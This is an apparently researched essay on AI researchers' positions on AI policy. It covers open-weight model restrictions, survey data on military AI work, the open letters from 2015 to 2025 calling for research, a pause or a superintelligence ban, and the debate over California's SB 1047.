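In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison counted 235 companies among the signatories. Google and OpenAI signed, although they keep their best models closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that did not sign.

The letter is poor evidence of what researchers think, because companies and other organisations signed it, not individuals. Opinions can differ even within one company. OpenAI signed the letter, although *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, had said a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape".

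Both sides also have money at stake. Critics accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its business of selling access to closed models. Nvidia, one of the letter's best-known signatories, sells the chips that open models run on. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right.

The dispute continued in September, when the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supported calls for more open American models. Later that month, Anthropic argued in a report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it.

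How much a restriction would achieve depends partly on how far open models are behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge.

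Suppose a closed model can find serious flaws in banking software, and its developer lets only trusted security teams use that ability. If open models are six months behind, the teams have about six months to fix the flaws before anyone can download a similar model. Someone who favours restriction could argue for using tests to lengthen that period. An advocate of openness could answer that smaller banks, which may not be among the trusted users, need a comparable model to defend themselves.

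One country's restrictions would also do little if developers elsewhere kept publishing. Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because doing so would be in its interest.

There are signs of agreement between people who publish open models and people who worry about them. In June 2026, Z.ai was one of four large developers that had not published a safety framework. By November, its staff had written one with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Tse and colleagues list the benefits of openness in the framework, including a wider distribution of power, but recommend a larger safety margin for open-weight models than for closed ones. They say tests for dangerous abilities should trigger action earlier for open-weight models because developers can do little after release.

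Tse and colleagues' framework covers misuse and accidents but leaves out another major concern, that people might lose control of AI, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this danger. A researcher who mainly fears misuse might therefore want strict rules for open models in particular, while one who mainly fears losing control might see a closed model inside a company as just as dangerous.

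Casper and colleagues also ask for more openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. This resembles the 2019 answers, in which researchers felt much more strongly about sharing methods than about sharing trained models. A company can publish weights while revealing almost nothing about how it tested them. Publishing detailed tests while keeping the weights private would allow some of the scrutiny outsiders want without an irreversible release.

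This leaves open who should decide. Lambert (2026) began *Open Language Models*, an October lecture to an AI safety class at Harvard, by asking who should control the technology and whether anyone can control an open platform.

### Opposition to military work

Researchers in the 2019 survey were closer to agreement about one military use of AI. Zhang and colleagues asked whether respondents would support or oppose researchers in their country working on three kinds of project:

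- lethal autonomous weapons for the country's military, meaning systems that can target and fire on their own once a person has activated them
- surveillance technology for its intelligence agencies
- software to improve military logistics, such as the storage and transport of food and weapons.

Each respondent saw two of the three projects. Those who opposed a project then said what they would do if their own organisation decided to take it on.

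| Answers in 2019 | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number asked | 306 | 289 | 281 |
| Opposed the work | 74% | 40% | 14% |
| Strongly opposed it | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Average, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) | −1.30 | −0.27 | 0.46 |
| Would avoid working on the project | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| Would sign a petition against it | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Would resign or threaten to | 31% | 11% | 2% |

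Most of these researchers did not reject all military work. On average, they slightly supported work on logistics and only mildly opposed work on surveillance.

Zhang and colleagues did not ask about lethal weapons that a person aims and fires, so their survey can't confirm that opposition to autonomous weapons reflects support for human control. Some respondents may have objected to the autonomy, and others to helping anyone build weapons. Distrust of armed forces may also have played a part. Respondents who did their research in the United States gave the US military an average trust rating of 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the American public on a similar scale in 2018.

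About 95 people, or 31%, said they would resign or threaten to resign. The survey combined these two responses, although threatening to resign is easier than resigning. Most respondents worked in universities, which are less likely than companies to receive such a contract, so many were describing a situation they would never face. Working in a university may not have affected their basic opinion of the weapons, since academics and industry staff opposed them almost equally, with averages of −1.31 and −1.29.

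In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the US Defense Department used AI to analyse images for military operations. Google decided not to renew its contract. In the survey a year later, 59% of respondents supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

Some companies have since become more open to military work. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. A year later the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to cut it off from federal work. Hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse the same two uses. OpenAI soon reached an agreement with the department, which it said included similar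 limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the deal.

Far more people signed the letter than are publicly known to have resigned. This roughly matches the survey, in which more respondents were willing to sign a petition than to resign or threaten to. It does not properly test the 31% figure, because neither Google nor OpenAI had announced that it would develop lethal autonomous weapons.

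Anthropic's objection may also have been narrower than that of many researchers. It said current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. Anthropic might therefore drop its objection if the technology became reliable, unlike a researcher who refuses to work on any weapon.

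## Open letters from 2015 to 2025: what each asked for and who signed

Five public texts from 2015 to 2025 show what prominent AI researchers jointly asked for. Agreement was widest on safety research and general principles. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But most company leaders did not sign the two texts that would have restricted what they could build.

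| Date | Request | Notable research signatories | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis | None obvious |
| January 2017 | 23 principles, including safety and human control | Bengio, Anca Dragan, Toby Walsh | Unclear, since only conference participants voted |
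| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Bengio, Russell, Gary Marcus | LeCun, Andrew Ng, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google |
| May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever | LeCun and the leaders of Meta |
| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it will be safe and the public supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Zeng Yi | No head of a leading AI company among the signatories named in the announcement |

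The Future of Life Institute organised four of the five letters. The other, the May 2023 statement, came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. Signature counts don't measure what share of researchers agree, but it is still informative when someone signs one text and not another.

### From more research to a ban

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, recommended research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". Some of its signatories later disagreed sharply. They included LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff now want to halt work towards superintelligence. Thomas Dietterich and Katja Grace, who later clashed over the AI Impacts survey, also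 signed.

*What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) cites the writer Scott Alexander, who found that sceptics and worried researchers recommended much the same thing. Both groups wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem, and neither wanted a ban. Researchers could easily agree on this because it called for more research without requiring anyone to stop what they were doing.

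Two years later the institute held a conference at Asilomar in California to find out whether the field had a shared vision. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers collected proposals from published reports and surveyed participants before the meeting. Small groups then revised the list, sometimes writing several competing versions of one principle. Participants voted on every version in a final survey, and the organisers kept only principles with at least 90% support.

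IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, counted 150 participants. Each principle needed 90% support, so up to 15 people could have withheld support from any one of them. The rule also limited the published list to principles that nearly all participants supported, however much they disagreed about the rest.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) come close to the claim that AI should be deployed safely, intentionally and under control. They state that AI systems should be safe throughout their working lives, "verifiably so where applicable and feasible", and that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". They also call for teams to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and for strict controls on systems that improve themselves. But they do not specify who should check compliance or what should happen to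 a company that ignores the principles.

Some signatories had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle against making strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but was bothered that it seemed to him to imply that superhuman AI might be an immediate danger. He worried much more about job losses and terrorists.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked every AI company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and governments should impose one if companies did not agree to it quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for audits, legal liability for harm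 and ways to identify AI-generated media. Products already on the market could stay, so the proposal would mainly have restricted development.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (30 May 2023) was a single 22-word sentence. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it proposed no specific measures. The organisers wanted to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously.

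### What a signature on the pause letter meant

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes why early signatories signed the pause letter. The two students sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. None of the people they spoke to had strong confidence that a pause was realistic, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears.

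Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter although he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University also signed, though he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Other signatories hoped to get regulators' attention, or to give companies an excuse to be more careful. They all thought AI development was moving too fast and that somebody needed to say so publicly.

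Thirty-seven people are a small, self-selected group, so the paper can't show how common each motive was among all the signatories. It does show that a well-known expert can sign a letter without agreeing with its text. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledges that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter, that most had no part in drafting it, and that someone maliciously added false names to an early version. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatories of the extinction statement by email or personal contact.

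### Why company leaders signed one text and not the others

Communications of the ACM noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google did not sign the pause letter. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, business leaders and scientists call for AI pause* found three DeepMind researchers but nobody from OpenAI among the letter's 1,125 signatures at the time. Two months later, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the extinction statement, as did executives from Microsoft and Google. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not sign it.

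Commercial interest is an obvious explanation, since the extinction statement required nothing of companies, while a pause would have delayed their next models. But it could also have been a reason to sign the pause letter. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, argued that the pause was aimed mainly at OpenAI and would let its competitors, including some signatories' employers, catch up. Elon Musk, who signed, launched the AI company xAI a few months later. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, signed both 2023 texts.

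Company leaders may also have wanted a pause but doubted that their rivals would keep to it. The Future of Life Institute believed this of the leading companies. OpenAI had publicly left open the possibility of a limit, writing that it might "at some point" be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. The pause letter quoted this and added, "That point is now."

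Sincere doubt about the remedy is also a plausible explanation, because many people with no AI company to protect shared it. The commentator Zvi writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it was deeply flawed, but signed both the extinction statement and the 2025 call for a prohibition. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* predicts that alignment research would stall during a pause because researchers would have no new evidence to test their theories against. Most of the conference authors surveyed in October 2023 did not want slower progress either.

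Bill Gates opposed the pause in April 2023, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023), but signed the extinction statement in May. That is consistent with worrying about the risk but doubting that a pause would help, though as a co-founder of Microsoft he was hardly a neutral observer.

Some people objected to the wording. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested comparing models by training computation, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4. The wording probably explains less about why company leaders didn't sign, since anyone who wanted a pause but disliked this text could have proposed a clearer one.

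Some company leaders may also have declined to sign because they distrusted the organisers. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which made some people suspicious. Yet all three founders of DeepMind had signed the institute's 2015 letter, so its involvement alone did not deter company leaders.

Commercial interest and sincere doubt would both lead a company head to sign the extinction statement and refuse the pause, so the signatures don't show which motive was behind the choice. A better test would be whether the same company heads accept a limit that reliably binds their competitors, which is closer to what some company employees asked for in 2026.

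### The ethics scholars' case

The pause letter's first reference was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of ever larger language models. Its listed authors rejected the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that the letter drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from harms companies were already causing, including exploiting workers and taking data without permission, flooding society with synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands.

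Gebru and colleagues also thought the letter's language hid who was responsible. If people talk about an AI system as a mind that might escape control, they may forget that a company chose to build it, sell it and profit from it. The group wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". They also objected to the idea of a race in which society could choose only the speed, because companies had chosen the direction too.

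Gebru and colleagues wanted to regulate the companies instead. Developers should have to disclose their training data and model designs, make sure their tools are safe, and answer for what those tools produce. The people most affected should have a say, including migrants under automated surveillance, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs. In some ways this would control deployment more strictly than a pause, which would have left every existing product alone.

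The Future of Life Institute replied that people can be concerned about both present and future harms, and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against present harms. Gebru and colleagues endorsed the letter's proposal to label synthetic media and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec contacted were themselves worried about misinformation, job losses and concentrated power.

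The letter's signatories asked for legal liability and raised concerns about propaganda and jobs, so it was too strong to say that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. But those requests came after the demand for a pause, which got most of the attention. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* made the related criticism that misinformation, effects on work and safety are real risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

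The one-sentence extinction statement was more open to this objection because it mentioned no present harm. An article in Scientific American responded by citing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and software that helps employers underpay their workers. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had said in the press release that governments needed to address both future and immediate risks.

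Whether they can do both depends partly on how limited attention and money are. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that resources are scarce enough that policymakers should put urgent harms first. It also treats superintelligence as remote. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could agree that resources are scarce but reach the opposite conclusion.

### LeCun and Ng's case

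LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team, rejected the alarm and the pause. They explained why in an April 2023 conversation, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*.

LeCun mainly argued that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. He compared AI to cars, which became safer as people added better brakes, seat belts and traffic signals. He argued that nobody could make human-level AI safe before there was a design for it, just as nobody could have designed a seat belt before there was a car. He expected such AI within decades, but thought future systems would work differently from current language models and be much easier to control. He also saw no reason why AI should want to dominate people, a drive he attributed to humans being a social species.

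Ng added that a pause would do harm by delaying useful applications in areas such as education and health care. He thought competing companies and countries would not stop voluntarily, and that a government ban on progress would be even worse. If AGI was 50 years away, he could not see how waiting six months at the start would help.

Ng wanted companies to release products "in a very controlled way", starting small so they could catch problems early. LeCun said a company should stop deploying a product if a trial revealed real harm. Ng also supported more safety research, auditing and transparency, as did the pause letter's signatories.

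The main disagreement is whether developers can learn safely from mistakes. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that the usual method of trying something and revising it might fail with advanced AI, because there could be "only one shot at getting something right". If so, by the time a small trial revealed harm, it could be too late. On LeCun's view, a pause would have delayed the experience that makes technology safe. He and Ng also argued that it was too early to worry, but that argument depended on AGI being decades away, which many people at the leading companies no longer believed by 2026.

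In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Russell answered another common criticism, saying that people who thought the letter banned AI research had misunderstood it. The institute added that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

In July 2023, opponents of the alarm about AI wrote their own open letter. Taylor (2023) quotes a supporter who said it showed that the technology community did not expect a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". Supporters of the earlier letters could also have claimed to speak for that community.

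### Who would declare a scientific consensus

The institute's statement of 22 October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement did not specify who would judge either condition or how much agreement would be enough.

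Even the statement's scope was uncertain. Its introductory text described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which announced the statement, used a lower threshold of outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which a company could reach well before the first.

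Signatories gave different descriptions of what they had signed. Russell called it only a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". They also differed on how safe AI should be. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", while Zvi wanted the risk to be very low but accepted that it would not be zero.

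Whether a ban on superintelligence is lifted could depend on which experts are asked and how many must agree. In October 2023, 47% of the conference authors asked put the chance of AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and 53% put it lower. If a government had treated anything below 10% as safe enough, the ban would have been lifted under a simple majority rule but kept under the 90% rule from Asilomar. If the government had instead asked the 59 existential risk leaders surveyed in 2026, the ban would have been kept even under a simple majority rule. That survey question was not about any particular design for superintelligence, and many people would find a 10% risk far too high, but anyone designing a real procedure would face the same choices.

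*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes how a prohibition could work. They would leave decisions mainly to governments, through an executive council that runs the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and other powerful countries could join later.

Scher and colleagues' plan would prohibit any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². By their figures, training the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, and gpt-oss-120b about five times. People could keep using existing models. The plan would also restrict some research into better algorithms, because these could allow superintelligence to be built with less computation. Scher and colleagues expect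 the halt might last decades.

This is much stricter than what some signatories expected. Zvi thought a reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect AI development for the next few years if superintelligence was as far off as the statement's opponents believed. Scher and colleagues want wide safety margins because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They concede that their plan would give up some of AI's benefits and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

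Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, objected to the condition that superintelligence be proved safe before anyone builds it. Zvi quotes him as saying he would have stayed silent if the signatories had said that nobody should ever build it. With the condition, he said, "I don't understand how existing research could really proceed." Scientists may need to study increasingly capable systems to learn how to control them, but a strict prohibition could stop them from building those systems. Ball also feared that enforcement would require a global body with almost unchecked power.

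Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", signed the statement and was surprised by Ball's reaction. He had assumed that the condition was a compromise to make the text more acceptable to people like Ball. Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and then work out a policy. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, compared the statement to early demands to ban child labour, made before anyone had settled exactly what "child" and "labour" meant. Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice.

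Tegmark's comparison defends signing a short statement well. It supports the consensus condition less well, because a government can set a minimum working age by law, whereas scientists would have to agree about a machine nobody has built. Any real policy would have to specify what evidence from weaker systems counts and who may collect it.

The condition of public support raises similar problems. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but some of that 95% may have had other views or no opinion. The poll also covered only the US, and a prohibition would need to bind many countries.

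This second condition goes beyond safety and control. If scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe and the public still did not want it, the prohibition would stay in force.

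## Support for safeguards and support for laws

Researchers who agree on a precaution often disagree about making it compulsory. In a May 2024 survey of conference authors, 68% wanted developers to immediately adopt safeguards against the risks of one kind of AI system, but 41% wanted governments to regulate it immediately. A few months later, some of the field's best-known researchers took opposite sides over SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. They disagreed about how likely the dangers were, whether a law should apply to models or to their uses, and who could be trusted to enforce it. California's governor vetoed the bill. A milder law, SB 53, passed in 2025 with much less public opposition from researchers.

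### One sample on safeguards, regulation and bans

The two percentages come from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a survey about AI that could have experiences, such as seeing a colour or feeling pain. The 582 respondents had published in 2022 at the conferences or in the journal that AI Impacts used for its 2023 survey. Each respondent rated seven of fourteen statements about such systems, chosen at random, so each statement received about 264 answers.

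| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 68% | 20% |
| Developers should implement safeguards once such systems exist or soon will | 50% | 39% |
| Governments should pass regulation now | 41% | 40% |
| Governments should pass regulation once such systems exist or soon will | 38% | 43% |
| Governments should discourage development and deployment | 24% | 55% |
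| Developers should never build such systems | 17% | 59% |
| Governments should ban such systems | 15% | 66% |
| Governments should never regulate such systems | 11% | 78% |

The 27-point drop in support from safeguards to regulation is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points. At least roughly a quarter of respondents must have wanted immediate safeguards without wanting immediate regulation.

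Of the researchers, 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate these systems. The shares who wanted regulation now (41%) and later (38%) add up to 79%, almost the same figure. This may mean that most researchers expect to need a law at some point but disagree about when. It is only one possible reading, because the statements went to different random groups and one person could agree with both.

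Most respondents' doubt that such systems existed yet can't explain the gap, because the statements about safeguards and regulation both included the word "now". Respondents may have trusted developers more than governments to handle an uncertain risk. Of those surveyed, 77% rated the expertise of technical AI researchers as very or extremely important for deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience, compared with 23% for policymakers.

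When asked the same questions, the American public supported both safeguards and regulation more than AI researchers did, and its support for the two differed less. In that sample, 85% wanted safeguards now, 66% wanted regulation now and 31% wanted a ban.

These percentages don't apply directly to frontier AI. The median researcher put the chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed at 1%, and the chance that one would exist by 2034 at 25%. Someone could think it premature to regulate a system that probably doesn't exist and still support a law on models that companies already sell. The statement about safeguards also didn't specify who might be harmed, so some respondents may have wanted to protect people from the AI, and others to protect the AI from suffering.

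Safeguards by developers were the most popular option and bans were among the least popular, and this order is more likely to hold for other kinds of AI. In the AAAI's survey, too, about 70% of respondents opposed halting work towards AGI until there was a way to fully control it.

### Too little regulation or too much

American experts leaned more clearly towards regulation when asked about AI in general. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, conducted between 14 August and 31 October 2024. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 conferences, which covered topics including business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Pew did not weight the results, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession well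 enough to correct for who answered, and it says they represent only the people who responded.

Of these experts, 56% worried more that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Another 21% were unsure, so at most 23% worried more that it would go too far.

This majority is compatible with the even split over immediate regulation in the May 2024 survey. Pew's sample was entirely American and included people who study AI's effects on society, and its question was broader. A respondent could worry about too little regulation without supporting a particular bill or even having one in mind.

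*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same Pew study, reports that 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Since 56% and 53% add up to 109%, at least 9% of the experts must have both feared too little regulation and doubted that the government could do it well. Similarly, 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, a view held by 60% of those at universities and 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar opinions of the government.

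About six in ten American adults in Pew's survey shared the worry about too little regulation. The size of such a majority depends partly on how many people are unsure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes another US survey, in which 41% of the public thought federal regulation would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and more than a third didn't know.

A newer survey from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, polled 350 foreign policy experts rather than AI researchers. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published after the Group of Seven summit of June 2026, reports that only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI by 2035. More than 80% expected the rules to be fragmented, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger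 for change. These are forecasts about governments, and someone who expects regulators to fall behind could conclude that they need more power or that it's pointless to rely on them.

### What SB 1047 would have required

While Pew's survey was under way, California came close to enacting a law that would have required several popular safety practices. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, and both houses passed the final version in late August 2024.

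The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered modified versions of these models if the modification used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, with the minimum costs changing only with inflation.

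The bill dealt with "critical harm", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Harm didn't count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

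Before training began, developers would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety plan with a testing procedure. They would also have had to publish the plan, with redactions where necessary, and give the state's attorney general the full version on request.

Before using or releasing the model, they had to assess whether it could cause or help cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. They could not go ahead if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. These rules covered internal use as well as public release, but not training or testing the model.

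Developers would also have needed an independent audit every year from 2026. They would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and would have been barred from punishing employees who raised concerns with the state.

The shutdown duty was narrower than much of the debate suggested. A "full shutdown" meant stopping a model's training and switching off every copy under the developer's control, so a company that had published a model's weights would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers.

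The bill didn't make developers pay for every crime committed with their models either. The attorney general could sue over a violation of the bill's duties, and a court would consider how good the developer's safety plan was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with other companies' plans. If criminals had used a model to attack a power grid and done $600 million of damage, a developer that had tested the model carefully and added sensible safeguards would have had a good defence, while one that had skipped its own tests could have owed large damages. Besides damages, a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations.

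### How likely the harms were

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (August 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Its signatories were three computer scientists (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell) and a law professor (Lawrence Lessig). They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years rather than decades.

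Equally prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, opposed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, whose work helped computers learn to recognise images, wrote an opinion article against the bill. Andrew Ng told Fortune (2024) that "there are sensible proposals for AI regulations," but he didn't think this bill was one of them.

The bill's sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies among its supporters. Nobody polled the field about the bill, so such lists don't show whether more researchers supported or opposed it.

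Some opponents doubted the danger. An opinion article in TIME said people still had a poor understanding of AI's uses, including harmful ones, and urged the governor not to give in to fear-mongering. LeCun and Ng had argued in 2023 that it was too early to worry about AI beyond human control. Li (2024), by contrast, accepted the bill's aim in Fortune. According to heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*, one of her complaints was that the bill ignored existing problems.

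Bengio and colleagues wrote that if the risks are science fiction, as some people thought, companies should have no objection to being accountable for preventing them. This is only partly convincing, because a company that never causes any harm would still have to pay for audits and lawyers, and might delay a useful model if it wasn't sure what a court would call reasonable. The opposing argument, that nobody understands the harmful uses well, is also only partly convincing, since poor understanding is a reason to test for them.

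The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos make the part of the bill about cyberattacks much harder to dismiss than it was in 2024. They are weaker evidence on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or cause a disaster on its own initiative.

### Models, uses and open weights

Even people who agreed about the danger could disagree about what the law should regulate. SB 1047 would have put duties on whoever trained a very large model. LeCun had argued in 2023 for the alternative, which was to regulate particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or lending, rather than the underlying model.

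Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He thought it would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model. He also warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public "a false sense of security".

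Newsom thought the bill was both too broad and too narrow, and both complaints follow from using size to decide which models to cover. The complaint that it was too narrow is stronger. The state could have lowered the threshold for computing power from 2027, but the bill still would not have covered a model that cost less than $100 million to train, unless it was an expensive modification of a larger model. As training gets cheaper, a fixed cost threshold covers fewer of the models that have a given dangerous capability.

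Rules on uses work well for a bank or hospital, which a regulator can inspect. They are less effective against a criminal who asks a model for help with a cyberattack, because that person is already breaking the law and will not apply for permission. The developer may be the only one able to prevent the attack, and SB 1047 was aimed at that kind of harm. Lawmakers could also adopt both approaches, since inspecting a hospital's diagnostic software does not interfere with testing a model for weapons knowledge.

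Li objected that developers would be responsible for misuse they could not foresee. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill did not require anyone to predict every use, only to have reasonable safeguards against a few very serious harms that it named. The text of the bill supports him, but Li's worry had some basis, because developers also had to describe how their tests dealt with later changes to the model, including changes by people who remove its safeguards. That is much harder to judge once anyone can download the model.

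For this reason, open-weight models became one of the most bitterly disputed issues. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes Li's warning that the bill would "cripple public sector and academic AI research", and reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, shared her concerns. No university was likely to spend $100 million on training a model, so the damage would have been indirect. Academics often study models that companies have published, and a company worried about lawsuits might stop publishing them. Fortune China (2024), which also carried Li's article, quotes her prediction that the bill would most harm the parts of the AI ecosystem that were already at a disadvantage.

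Wiener denied that the bill would have this effect. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, he said it already reflected open-source developers' concerns, for example by setting a $10 million threshold for modified models and by not requiring developers to shut down copies outside their control.

Bengio (2024), replying to Li in Fortune, also defended the exemption, but wrote that complying with the bill would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He wrote that companies should not be able to satisfy the bill just by forbidding illegal use in their terms of service. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. This broke the developer's terms, but nobody could take the model back.

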